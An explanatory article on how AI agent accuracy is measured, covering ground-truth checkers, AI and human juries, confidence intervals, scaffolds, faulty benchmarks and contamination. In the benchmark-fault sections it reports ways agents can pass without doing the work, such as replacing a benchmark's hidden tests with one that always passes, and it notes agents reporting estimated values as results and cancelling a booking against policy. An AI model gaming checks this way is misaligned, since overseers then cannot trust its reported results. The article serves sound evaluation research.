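# Measuring the accuracy of AI agents: ground-truth scoring and jury scoring

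## What does it mean to call an AI agent accurate?

The accuracy of an AI agent is the share of its attempts at a set of tasks that are correct, or at least acceptable, by a stated standard. An agent is an AI model together with the software, tools and instructions that let it carry out a task in several steps. It can search a database, run code or send a message, then use the result to choose the next step. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and prepare reports, and they usually want to know how often an agent gets such work right before handing it over.

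There are two common ways to produce that number. In ground-truth scoring, someone fixes the correct result beforehand, and a program compares the agent's result with it. In jury scoring, several people or AI models judge the work, and the evaluator combines their verdicts into a score. The distinction between the two is not sharp. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen describes the older practice for evaluating fraud-detection models, in which expert analysts label transactions as fraudulent or not and developers compare each model's predictions with those labels. The labels serve as ground truth, but they are also human judgments, made before the comparison.

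That practice suits a model that takes one input and gives one output. Agents work over many steps, change things as they go, and may succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. El Filali and Bedar (2026) therefore argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that a single correct output proves nothing about an agent, and that evaluators have to ask how it behaves over time and under varying conditions.

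### A refund and a letter

Suppose a shop uses an agent for customer service. A customer has two recent orders, a kettle and a toaster, each for $40. The kettle arrived cracked, and the customer wants the money back. The agent must refund the kettle order and then write the customer a letter about it.

This is one task, meaning a piece of work with defined inputs and a defined standard of success. One attempt at it is a run. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, calls a run a "trial" and recommends several for each task because results vary from one to the next. Any score measures the model and its surrounding software together. If the shop keeps the model but changes the search tool, it has a different agent and needs to test again.

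A run produces a transcript, which is the record of everything the agent wrote and did, and an outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. These can conflict. For example, the agent may tell a customer in a letter that a refund has gone through when the shop's database contains no refund. An evaluator who reads only the letter will then misjudge the run.

For the refund, the shop can write down a reference answer, meaning a result that it fixes in advance as correct: $40 returned on the kettle order, nothing returned on the toaster, no other change. A checker, usually a program, compares the database after the run with this answer and gives a pass or a fail. (Other checkers run tests or look for particular actions.)

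Nobody can write down a single correct letter in the same way, because thousands of letters would do, and some are better than others. To score the letter, the shop might use a jury of two or more judges, called jurors, who can be human or AI. The shop combines their separate verdicts on the same letter into one score, for instance by majority vote. To keep the jurors to the same questions, the shop can give them a rubric, a written list of criteria such as "explains when the money will arrive" and "apologises without blaming the customer". *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of governments that work together on testing AI, defines a rubric more narrowly as a set of distinct scoring levels, developed with experts in the field, with explicit criteria for each level.

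### From one right answer to disputed quality

The refund is at one end of a range because it has a single correct final state, and everyone who knows the shop's policy would agree on it.

Tasks a little further along have countless right answers, but a program can still check them. Huyen's example is a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Programmers could write it in many ways, but no one has to list them, because a checker can run the function on 15 and 20 and fail it if the result isn't 5. A program can also check parts of the letter, such as whether it mentions $40 and the kettle's order number, however the agent phrases the rest.

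Other qualities are hard to test with a program, but nearly every reader would agree on them. For example, most people would immediately recognize a sarcastic apology as a bad one. A question can therefore need human-like judgment without being a matter of taste, which matters for the later argument about juries.

At the far end, informed people judge the same work differently. They may disagree about whether the letter should offer a discount on the next purchase, or whether a third paragraph is considerate or tiresome. Research reports raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Anthropic notes that experts may disagree on whether a report is comprehensive, and that a market survey and a scientific report call for different standards.

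Most jobs include some parts that a program can check and others that need judgment. Anthropic's example, in which an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer, combines several kinds of scoring. A program checks that the database shows the ticket as resolved and the refund as processed. It also checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100 and finished within ten turns of conversation. An AI judge then uses a rubric to assess whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its reply on the policy it had looked up.

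That last criterion, whether the reply agrees with the policy, is a question of fact, but Anthropic's example gives it to a judge because a program that compares free text with a policy is awkward to write. Even the refund, the most checkable part of the job, can require judgment. If the shop's policy allows "reasonable" exceptions for late claims, two managers could decide the same claim differently. So "subjective" usually describes only part of a task, and an evaluator has to check each part to find out which ones are subjective.

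Testing only the checkable parts avoids the trouble but can leave out requests that customers make. Anthropic's advice on writing tests leans a little in this direction: a good task is one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and a task that falls short of this needs refinement. This is sensible for building a dependable test, but a team that applies it strictly will reword or drop the requests on which experts disagree, even though customers will keep making them. NAAIMES warns of a similar drift, in which the decision to automate scoring leads evaluators towards what a machine can readily score and away from what they wanted to know.

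The drift probably makes agents look better than they are. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested AI models on work that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart when given many examples of Epoch's house style to follow, while one of Epoch's designers made a clean and simple one.

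### Correct by whose standard?

Evaluators often report accuracy as one figure. NIST's *New Report*, from the US government's standards institute, describes it as the proportion of correct outputs across the items of a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). Evaluators must decide what counts as correct. Suppose the shop scores 100 runs and finds that the refund is right in 90, the letter is acceptable in 80, and both are in 74. The shop could correctly report the agent's accuracy as 90%, 80% or 74%, depending on whether it defines success as a correct refund, an acceptable letter, or both.

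The choice matters more as the number of criteria grows. If an agent meets each of 20 criteria 90% of the time and its failures are independent, it will meet all 20 in only about 12% of runs (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). Real failures tend to cluster in the hard tasks, which narrows the gap between the two figures, but it can still be large. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-Briefcase, in which models work through thousands of messy files and competing demands to produce complex documents. In its June 2026 results, Claude Fable 5 passed a larger share of the rubric's checks than any other model, but it passed every check on only 3% of the tasks.

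Hong and colleagues found the same kind of gap when they graded models by the standards they apply to human colleagues. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those tasks had a person submitted it, so the models would have scored zero if only ready-to-use work counted. Some of the 65% may also have come from the easier items. The choice of tasks, however, lowered the average: the evaluators had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably most of the time, leaving only tasks that models still found difficult. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round in which none of the six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met Epoch's standard for its employees.

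A third possible standard is whether a customer would accept the work. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with a paid professional's and count the project as a success only if the AI's version is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent at the benchmark's release succeeded on 2.5% of projects, and Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%. The difference between these percentages and Epoch's doesn't isolate the effect of the standard, because the tasks also differ. Artificial Analysis offers a cleaner comparison because it counts one model's results on the same set of work in two ways.

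After choosing a standard, an evaluator still has to say which tasks the accuracy figure covers. A shop that tests its agent on 50 old complaints learns how the agent handles those 50, but it wants to know how the agent will handle next month's. NIST separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the evaluator has seen only a sample of that population. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

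An average success rate also doesn't show how consistently an agent succeeds across repeated runs. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its runs. The chance that it succeeds three times in a row is 0.75 cubed, or about 42%. A customer who has to contact the shop three times will care more about the 42%.

### Repeatable and wrong

The method of scoring needs testing as well as the agent. The reliability of a score is the degree to which scoring the same work again, or with other raters, gives the same result. Its validity is the degree to which it measures what people take it to measure. (Engineers also speak of a reliable agent, one that performs consistently, but that is a property of the agent and not of the score.)

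Suppose the shop's checker tests only whether the customer has received $40. If the agent refunds the toaster by mistake, the checker still passes the run, because the toaster also cost $40. Repeating the check on the same run would give the same result every time, so the score is perfectly reliable even though it is wrong.

The same thing happens with AI judges. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) collected 2,160 runs of agents on simulated airline and retail customer service and had an AI judge read the transcripts. On a second reading, the judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with ground-truth scoring on only 56.2% of runs. Reference answers can be mistaken too, so we can't tell from disagreement alone which method is wrong, but we can in some individual cases. In one, the agent cancelled a reservation at a customer's request even though the airline's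 policy did not allow it to. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the run.

Adding jurors does not necessarily make scores more accurate. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) considers a panel that scores an agent's conversations with simulated customers who do not behave like real ones. Even if the panel agrees on every score, the result is "a high-reliability measurement of the wrong thing". A more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate either. Huyen cites a 2023 experiment in which adding worked examples to the instructions raised GPT-4's consistency as a judge from 65% to 77.5%, but warns that a consistent judge may keep making the same mistakes.

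Part of the difficulty is that reliability is much easier to measure than validity. An evaluator can measure reliability by repeating the scoring and counting the changes, without knowing any of the right answers. To test validity, the evaluator has to compare the scores with something else, such as careful labels from people who know the policy, which may also be wrong.

A score can be wrong about a run in two ways. It can be a false pass, where bad work is scored as good, as with the cancelled reservation, or a false fail, where good work is scored as bad. Anthropic gives an example of a false fail from CORE-Bench, a test in which agents try to reproduce published research results. The expected answer was 96.124991…, and the checker marked "96.12" as wrong.

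Other cases are harder to classify. On an airline task, Claude Opus 4.5 found and used a loophole in the booking policy, and the checker marked the run as a fail. Anthropic regards the agent's solution as better for the user, which would make this a false fail. But the verdict might well be correct by the airline's standards.

The two kinds of error can also cancel out in the total. Let *a* be the true share of good runs, *f* the share of good runs that the scorer fails, and *p* the share of bad runs that it passes. The reported accuracy is then *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*p*. Suppose that 80 of the shop's 100 runs are good, and that the scorer fails 10 of the good runs and passes 10 of the bad ones. The reported accuracy is (70 + 10)/100 = 80%, which matches the true accuracy even though the scorer misjudged 20 runs. That may be tolerable if the shop only wants the total, but not if it plans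 to use the individual verdicts to decide which letters can go out without a person reading them.

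## How is an agent scored against a known answer?

In ground-truth scoring, most of the work comes before the agent starts. Once the shop has written its reference answer for the kettle refund, it can score thousands of runs overnight for almost nothing, and the same run always gets the same verdict. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) describe this trade-off in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents. They prepare each task slowly and carefully so that they can score it quickly, without "subjective and noisy human judgments".

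The program may compare a single value, the contents of a database, the behaviour of code or the meaning of a short answer, and what it can detect depends on which of these it compares.

### Matching a value

The simplest checker compares the agent's final answer with the reference character by character. This works for an order number, which has one correct form, but it is too strict for an amount that an agent could write as "$40", "$40.00" or "forty dollars". An evaluator can avoid failing some of these correct answers by telling the agent which format to use, or by converting every answer to a plain number first.

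Numbers that come from a measurement or a simulation also need a tolerance. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional computer work, includes a task in which agents simulate the moulding of a plastic part. The checker accepts a reported pressure, time or weight within 1% of the reference. The right tolerance depends on the job. For the kettle refund, a 1% tolerance would allow an error of 40 cents, and the customer could reasonably complain about losing it.

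If the answer is part of a longer reply, the checker can search the reply for it. In one τ-bench task, a customer wants to know how much money two options would save, and the checker looks for "54.04" and "41.64" in the agent's messages. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that such a search can pass bad answers. A search for "$40" would pass the reply "I cannot refund $40", and an agent can also pass by listing every plausible answer.

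Matching the known answer doesn't show where the value came from. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that makes up a plausible value can get the same score as one that calculated it.

### Comparing the final database

For the refund, the agent's actions matter more than its messages. In τ-bench, every run of a task starts from the same simulated database, and an AI model plays the customer. The agent uses tools to look up and change records. When the conversation ends, the checker tests whether the database is identical to the reference database and whether the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed. Each test gives a score of 0 or 1, and the checker multiplies the scores, so the agent has to pass both.

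This only works if the task has a single correct outcome. If the simulated customer has no instructions about payment, for example, it may choose a different card in each run, and the final databases will differ even though the agent has made no mistake. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote the customer's instructions until they could find no ambiguity. They ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected every task on which it rarely or never succeeded.

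The reference database comes from a correct sequence of tool calls, but, as *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains, the agent only has to reach an equivalent state. It can ask its questions in another order or look up extra records. Because the check compares only the resulting state, it doesn't measure how efficiently the agent worked or how it treated the customer, and it misses some policy violations. For example, an agent might issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the τ-bench policy forbids, and the database would look the same as if it had asked. Yao and colleagues therefore call a pass necessary but perhaps not sufficient for success.

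*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extends the benchmark to technical support, where the customer also has to act, for instance by turning off airplane mode on a simulated phone. Its checker can test particular facts about the final state, such as whether the phone has service, and ignore everything else. It can also search the transcript for the expected actions. The phone-support tasks are scored only on the facts about the final state, since the customer mainly wants a working phone.

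These methods can give different scores for the same refund. In this example, the shop's database records each refund and each reversal on its own line. The table shows how three checkers would score six runs.

| What the agent does | Database identical to the reference? | Kettle total $40, toaster total $0? | Transcript contains a $40 kettle refund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds $40 on the kettle | Pass | Pass | Pass |
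| Opens six unrelated orders, then refunds $40 on the kettle | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Refunds the toaster, reverses that, then refunds $40 on the kettle | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Refunds the kettle in two payments of $20 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Refunds $40 on the kettle without checking who the customer is | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Refunds $40 on the toaster | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The third and fourth runs return the right amount of money by an unexpected path. The customer still ends up with $40, but the reversed toaster refund leaves two extra lines in the accounts, and the shop's reference answer allowed "no other change". If the shop minds the extra lines, the run should fail the strict comparison; otherwise, the shop should check the totals instead.

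The fifth run is more worrying, because all three checkers pass it even though the agent could have sent the money to a stranger. To catch this, the shop has to add a check that the agent verified the customer's identity, as Anthropic does in its refund example.

Checking only a few facts has a weakness too, because the checker misses any damage its author did not think of. An agent that refunded the kettle correctly and then deleted the customer's address would pass the check on totals. Zhu and colleagues recommend that a reference cover every state a successful run could produce, and that the checker also examine parts of the database that the task should not change.

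### Running tests on changed code

When the task is to change software, the checker can run the changed software. The best-known example is SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from bugs that programmers have already fixed. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes a version with 500 bugs from twelve popular Python projects. The agent receives the code as it was before the fix and the original bug report, and must write its own fix.

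The checker then runs two sets of tests. The first contains tests that failed because of the bug and should now pass. The second contains tests that passed before and should still pass if the agent has not broken anything else. If a bug makes the shop's software refund only $36 for a $40 kettle, one test would check that the refund is now $40, and others would check that ordinary purchases still work. The agent must pass every test without seeing any of them, as OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains.

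The tests check only what the agent's code does, and only in the situations that someone wrote a test for. Brand and Denain note that a fix can pass every test and still introduce a new bug. The tests also don't measure whether the code is easy to read.

The tests can also be too strict. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how the research group runs the benchmark, gives the example of an agent that sensibly renames a function. The hidden tests still call the function by its old name, so the fix fails. Some tests are faulty and reject correct fixes.

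The evaluator also has to hide the known answer from the agent. A software project's history normally includes the later fix, so Epoch AI deletes that part of the history and cuts off internet access before each run.

SWE-bench Verified no longer separates the best models well. In Vals AI's September results (*SWE-bench Verified*, 2026), Claude Opus 5 passed 97% of the tasks, and six other models passed at least 95%. Evaluators have moved to harder benchmarks of the same kind, such as SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages.

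### Using an AI model to compare answers

Some questions have a short, known answer that can be worded in many ways. Suppose a customer asks when a refund will arrive. The reference answer is "within five working days", and the agent writes "by next Friday". A simple text comparison would mark this wrong, even though it could be correct, depending on today's date. An evaluator can instead give an AI model the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, and ask it whether the two answers agree. Epoch AI cites SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, as a benchmark that works this way.

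This is still ground-truth scoring, because a person has already decided what is correct. The scoring model doesn't need the shop's refund policy, and it doesn't have to judge whether five days is a reasonable wait. It can still misread an answer, though, and Epoch AI warns that the choice of scoring model can noticeably change the scores. Zhu and colleagues recommend testing the model's accuracy and consistency in a pilot study before anyone relies on it.

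Comparing an agent's work with a reference can also involve judgment. Sun and colleagues use AI models to compare some images with a reference, and write narrow yes-or-no questions to limit the models to comparing. One question is whether a recreated game has the same map layout as the original, which is clearly a comparison. Another is "Is the final material appearance acceptable enough to pass?" To answer that, the model has to decide for itself what is acceptable, which is much closer to what a juror does.

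### From runs to a score

To get an accuracy figure from individual verdicts, an evaluator usually works out the share of successful runs for each task and then averages these shares across tasks. Every task then counts equally, even if some had more runs than others. (How often an agent succeeds on every one of several runs is a separate measure.)

The evaluator also has to decide which runs count. OpenAI excluded 23 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks from some of its tests because of technical problems, and Epoch AI excludes 16. If a run crashes because the model's provider is overloaded, the shop can reasonably discard it when comparing two models. But if the shop wants to know how many customers will get their refunds, it should count any crash that could also happen in real use.

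Suppose that the shop draws 100 refund requests at random from last year's records and runs the agent once on each. The agent passes 85. Another 100 requests would probably have given a slightly different number, so the shop should report a range as well as the 85%. A good choice for pass rates is the Wilson interval. If *p* is the share of passes and *n* is the number of independent tasks, the ends of the interval are

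(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.85 and *n* = 100, this gives about 77% to 91%. Roughly speaking, these are the true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. An agent with a true rate of 70% would be very unlikely to pass 85 tasks out of 100.

The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives almost the same interval here, 78% to 92%, but it is unreliable for agents that pass almost all or almost none of their tasks. If the agent passed all 100 tasks, the simpler formula would give 100% with no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval would run from 96% to 100%.

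An interval of 77% to 91% is wide. A rival agent that passed 80 of 100 tasks would have an interval of about 71% to 87%, so a lead of five tasks is weak evidence that the first agent is better. The shop would need about 400 tasks to halve the width. Even then, the interval would account only for chance in which tasks were sampled, not for mistakes by the checker or changes in what customers ask for next year.

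Repeating a task usually adds less information than running a new one, because some requests are harder than others and an agent that fails a hard one will often fail it again. Suppose that the shop has only 20 requests, runs the agent five times on each, and again gets 85 passes in 100 runs. Putting *n* = 100 into the formula would make the interval too narrow. In the extreme case, the agent passes 17 requests every time and fails the other three every time. The repeats then add no information, and the correct interval is the one for 17 passes in 20 tasks, about 64% to 95%.

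Most cases lie between these extremes. Sediqin and colleagues divide the variation in scores into differences between tasks and differences between runs of the same task. If *ρ* is the share that comes from differences between tasks, then *m* runs on each of *n* tasks carry about as much information as *nm*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent tasks, according to a standard formula from survey statistics. If *ρ* is 0.5, the shop's 100 runs are equivalent to about 33 independent tasks, and the interval is about 69% to 93%.

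Repeated runs still help measure how consistent an agent is. Sediqin and colleagues ran five agents on 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, five times each. Depending on the agent, between 18% and 46% of the tasks changed between pass, partial success and fail from run to run. They also cite a study by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus of 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, in which single-run scores varied by up to 6 percentage points.

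### The model and its software

The shop's 85% is a score for the model together with the software around it, which developers call a scaffold or a harness. The scaffold supplies the tools and instructions, runs the model's commands and controls how much of the earlier work the model can still see.

Changing the scaffold can change the score a lot. Epoch AI reports differences on SWE-bench Verified of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. In earlier cases listed by Brand and Denain, Claude 3.7 went from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold, and GPT-4o went from 23% to 33.2% when moved from one public scaffold to another. Some scaffolds raise the score by having the model write several fixes and choosing the best, which costs more.

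Brand and Denain conclude that the scaffold matters as much as the model, but Sun and colleagues found that the model mattered more on Agents' Last Exam. The pass rate varied by 16.8 percentage points across models using the same scaffold, compared with 4.9 points across scaffolds for GPT-5.5 and 7.2 points for Claude Opus 4.7.

That comparison probably understates the effect of the scaffold. Sun and colleagues tested many more models than scaffolds, and some of the models were weak, which makes a wide spread among models more likely. The comparison also leaves out a larger gap between scaffolds. GPT-5.4 passed 20.5% of the tasks with a scaffold called OpenClaw but only 7.2% with Codex. When both models used OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 was only 0.6 points ahead of GPT-5.4. The scaffold can therefore easily matter more than the choice between two strong models.

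Even the programming interface used to connect to a model can affect its score. The developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one, according to Epoch AI. On benchmarks where a second AI model plays the customer, a different simulated customer may also make the task easier or harder.

The right scaffold depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. To compare models, it makes sense to use the same scaffold for all of them, as the Center for AI Safety does in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. But that scaffold may suit some models better than others, so the results may not show each model's best performance. The shop should test the model with the software it plans to use.

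### Checkable scoring in professional work

Automatic checking suits refunds and bug fixes, and Agents' Last Exam extends it to professional work in 55 fields, including finance, engineering, medicine and animation. More than 250 experts helped build the benchmark, many by contributing completed projects, which supply many of the reference answers. In the tasks Sun and colleagues have published, ordinary programs score 93.2% of the workflows, and AI models help score the other 6.8%.

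One task asks the agent to write instructions for a milling machine. The checker simulates the cutting and gives a zero if the tool collides with anything. Otherwise, it compares the simulated part with the reference part at 10,000 points on the surface. The share of points within 0.3 mm counts for 70% of the score, and the share within 2 mm counts for 30%. The shop could score its refund similarly, with zero for any refund on the toaster and partial credit for the rest.

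This score still depends on human judgment, because someone had to decide that 0.3 mm was close enough and that it should count for 70%. But they decided this once, in advance, and the checker applies the same rule to every agent.

Sun and colleagues give several reasons for avoiding AI judges. Developers keep updating AI models, so a new version of the judge could change the ranking of agents that had not changed. A general question such as "Does the result look right?" is also too vague to separate correct work from nearly correct work, which is where precision matters most in a hard benchmark. And anyone with the saved files can rerun an ordinary scoring program without paying for a model.

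Sun and colleagues chose the tasks partly for their checkability, so the figure of 93.2% does not mean that programs could check 93.2% of professional work. If the only way to score a proposed task was to ask an AI model whether the result looked correct, they redesigned the task or dropped it. For example, they consider "Design an RPG game with monsters" unsuitable because it has no checkable target. In their better version, the agent has to reproduce an existing game, so a program can compare the maps and characters with the original. This is a demanding test of skill with the software, but it leaves out deciding what would make a good game, which is a large part of a designer's job.

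Other benchmarks score agents differently. *ShellBench* (2026) describes AutomationBench, which gives agents 600 business workflows across 47 simulated apps, adds misleading records, and checks the final state with a program. APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and legal work, uses an AI judge with a rubric. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index rely on human experts, according to the survey *Work Agents* (2026).

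Agents have improved quickly on professional tasks with checkable answers. In results Sun and colleagues published in June 2026, the best agent fully passed 24% of the tasks. By late November, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 45.9%, although the set of tasks had also changed. With partial credit, its average score was 77.4%.

An agent can earn partial credit for a report that may not be safe to use. On the plastic-moulding task, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.476. It had set up the simulation correctly but estimated some of the reported values instead of taking them from the finished simulation. An engineer who received that report could not safely use the correct parts without knowing which ones they were.

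## How often is the answer key or the checker wrong?

A ground-truth score is right only if the reference answer is correct and the checker applies it fairly. Reviewers who rechecked several well-known benchmarks in 2026 found faults in roughly a sixth to two-fifths of the tasks, even though experts had approved many of those tasks before release. Some faults make good work fail and others let bad work pass, so it isn't obvious in advance whether a score is too low or too high.

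### Passing without doing anything

Zhu and colleagues turned their advice for benchmark builders into an Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which rests on two conditions. Task validity requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the evaluator wants to test. Outcome validity requires that the checker passes a run if and only if the agent did the task.

The airline tasks in τ-bench show how task validity can fail. In 38% of them, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. An agent that does nothing leaves the database unchanged, just as a correct refusal does. Zhu and colleagues tested an "agent" that returned only empty replies, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The problem is much smaller in the retail tasks, only 6% of which are impossible.

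The shop could easily make the same mistake. If one of its test customers wants a refund on a three-year-old kettle, an agent that crashes at the start of the conversation will leave the database in the correct state. The checker should also require a message telling the customer that the shop can't give the refund.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found that seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how their creators reported results. These counts don't show how common faults are across all benchmarks, because Zhu and colleagues picked the ten for their popularity and variety. They also don't measure how much each fault matters, which varies widely. In WebArena, a test of using websites, the faults raised scores by about 1 to 5 percentage points. In SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming, an agent could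 score 100% without solving anything. The benchmark kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but the agent didn't need the password to replace them with a test that always passes.

KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. Its checker ran each program on random numbers but always in arrays of the same shape and layout, so programs that would have failed on other shapes passed.

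Faults can also lower scores. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer, and some of its tasks use live websites. By the time of the review, changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section. This lowered one leading agent's score in that section by 28 points.

### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 bug-fixing tasks. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. They found that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

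The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of all 500 in the benchmark. OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. Broken tasks are likely to be common in such a group, so the 59.4% is not evidence that most of the benchmark is broken.

The true share could well be higher, since the engineers didn't audit the other 362 tasks. Because o3 passed those consistently, any faults there are more likely to be weak tests that accept incorrect fixes. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Yu and others, who found that agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct fix.

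In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. For example, the hidden tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description omitted. One description covers a single problem with a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

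OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The next day, a writer on the forum LessWrong objected in a post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*.

OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. In one review, AI agents examined the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In the other, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation of the benchmark. Again, there may be more, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

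OpenAI sorted the faults into four main kinds. The table shows how each could arise in the shop's refund test.

| Fault | Usual effect | Example in the shop's test |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Good work fails | The checker rejects two payments of $20, although the shop would accept them |
| Underspecified instructions | Good work fails | The checker looks for a note on the customer's account, but the task doesn't ask for one |
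| Tests that cover too little | Bad work passes | The checker tests only whether the customer received $40, so it passes a refund on the toaster |
| Misleading instructions | Good work fails | The task says to refund the latest order, but the kettle was the earlier one |

The engineers and the AI agents differed most over tests that cover too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI agents chose it in 4.1%. Such faults are probably easy to miss because nothing looks wrong when a bad fix passes. Even good tests can pass a fix that the project's maintainers would reject.

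### Contamination

Some models' training data included a benchmark's tasks or solutions, a problem called contamination. It is hard to avoid with SWE-bench because the tasks come from public software projects and the original fixes are online.

To check whether models had already seen the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 could vary its approach over 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini gave the line numbers of a fix when asked for a task by its identifier. Because GPT-5 could see the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much in the worst cases.

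This shows that the models memorized some of the material, but not how much that helps when they are just trying to fix a bug. Better evidence on that comes from 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI considered them almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't mention. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter was added to the software in about version 4.1.

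Contamination makes overly strict tests more harmful because the score then partly measures memory. A model that remembers the original fix will pass, while a model that works out its own solution may fail because it chose a different name.

This may help explain why scores on SWE-bench Verified are now so high. If 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty, an agent that passed every task except those would score 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97% in Vals AI's results. If it attempted all 500 tasks, it must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. It could have remembered the fixes or guessed the missing requirements from the surrounding code, and some of the 82 tasks may be very hard rather than impossible.

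One of SWE-bench's creators replied on Hacker News that the benchmark was saturated at 93.9%, as all benchmarks eventually are, and that models below that score still had room to improve. That's true, but a higher score could come from better memory as well as better programming.

When OpenAI ran the same kind of check on SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

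### Wrong answers outside programming

Benchmark builders can reduce contamination by keeping tasks private, but private tasks can still have wrong answers. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, of which Epoch AI has published only twelve. Checking is simple because the model submits a short program that returns the answer. Yet Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that an update on June 12, 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338.

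Expert mathematicians had reviewed every FrontierMath problem before release. Epoch AI had also commissioned second reviews of a random sample, which found errors in about 1 problem in 20. When Epoch later published *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be conservative. The eventual figure was four times as high. A low count of known errors may only mean that the problems haven't been checked thoroughly.

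In the widest search so far, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI auditor built on Claude Opus 4.7 to read the instructions, tests and reference answers for 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The auditor reported major faults, which make a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of the tasks, and only minor faults in another 15.1%. For example, one benchmark's answer key wrongly gives a royal palace as the kind of place that Fra Angelico's *Annunciation*, in the convent of San Marco in Florence, was made for.

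The share of tasks with major faults varied widely by field:

| Field | Tasks with major faults |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 13.2% |
| Coding | 14.1% |
| Agents and tool use | 20.6% |
| Professional work | 38.4% |
| Medicine | 41.5% |
| Safety | 42.2% |

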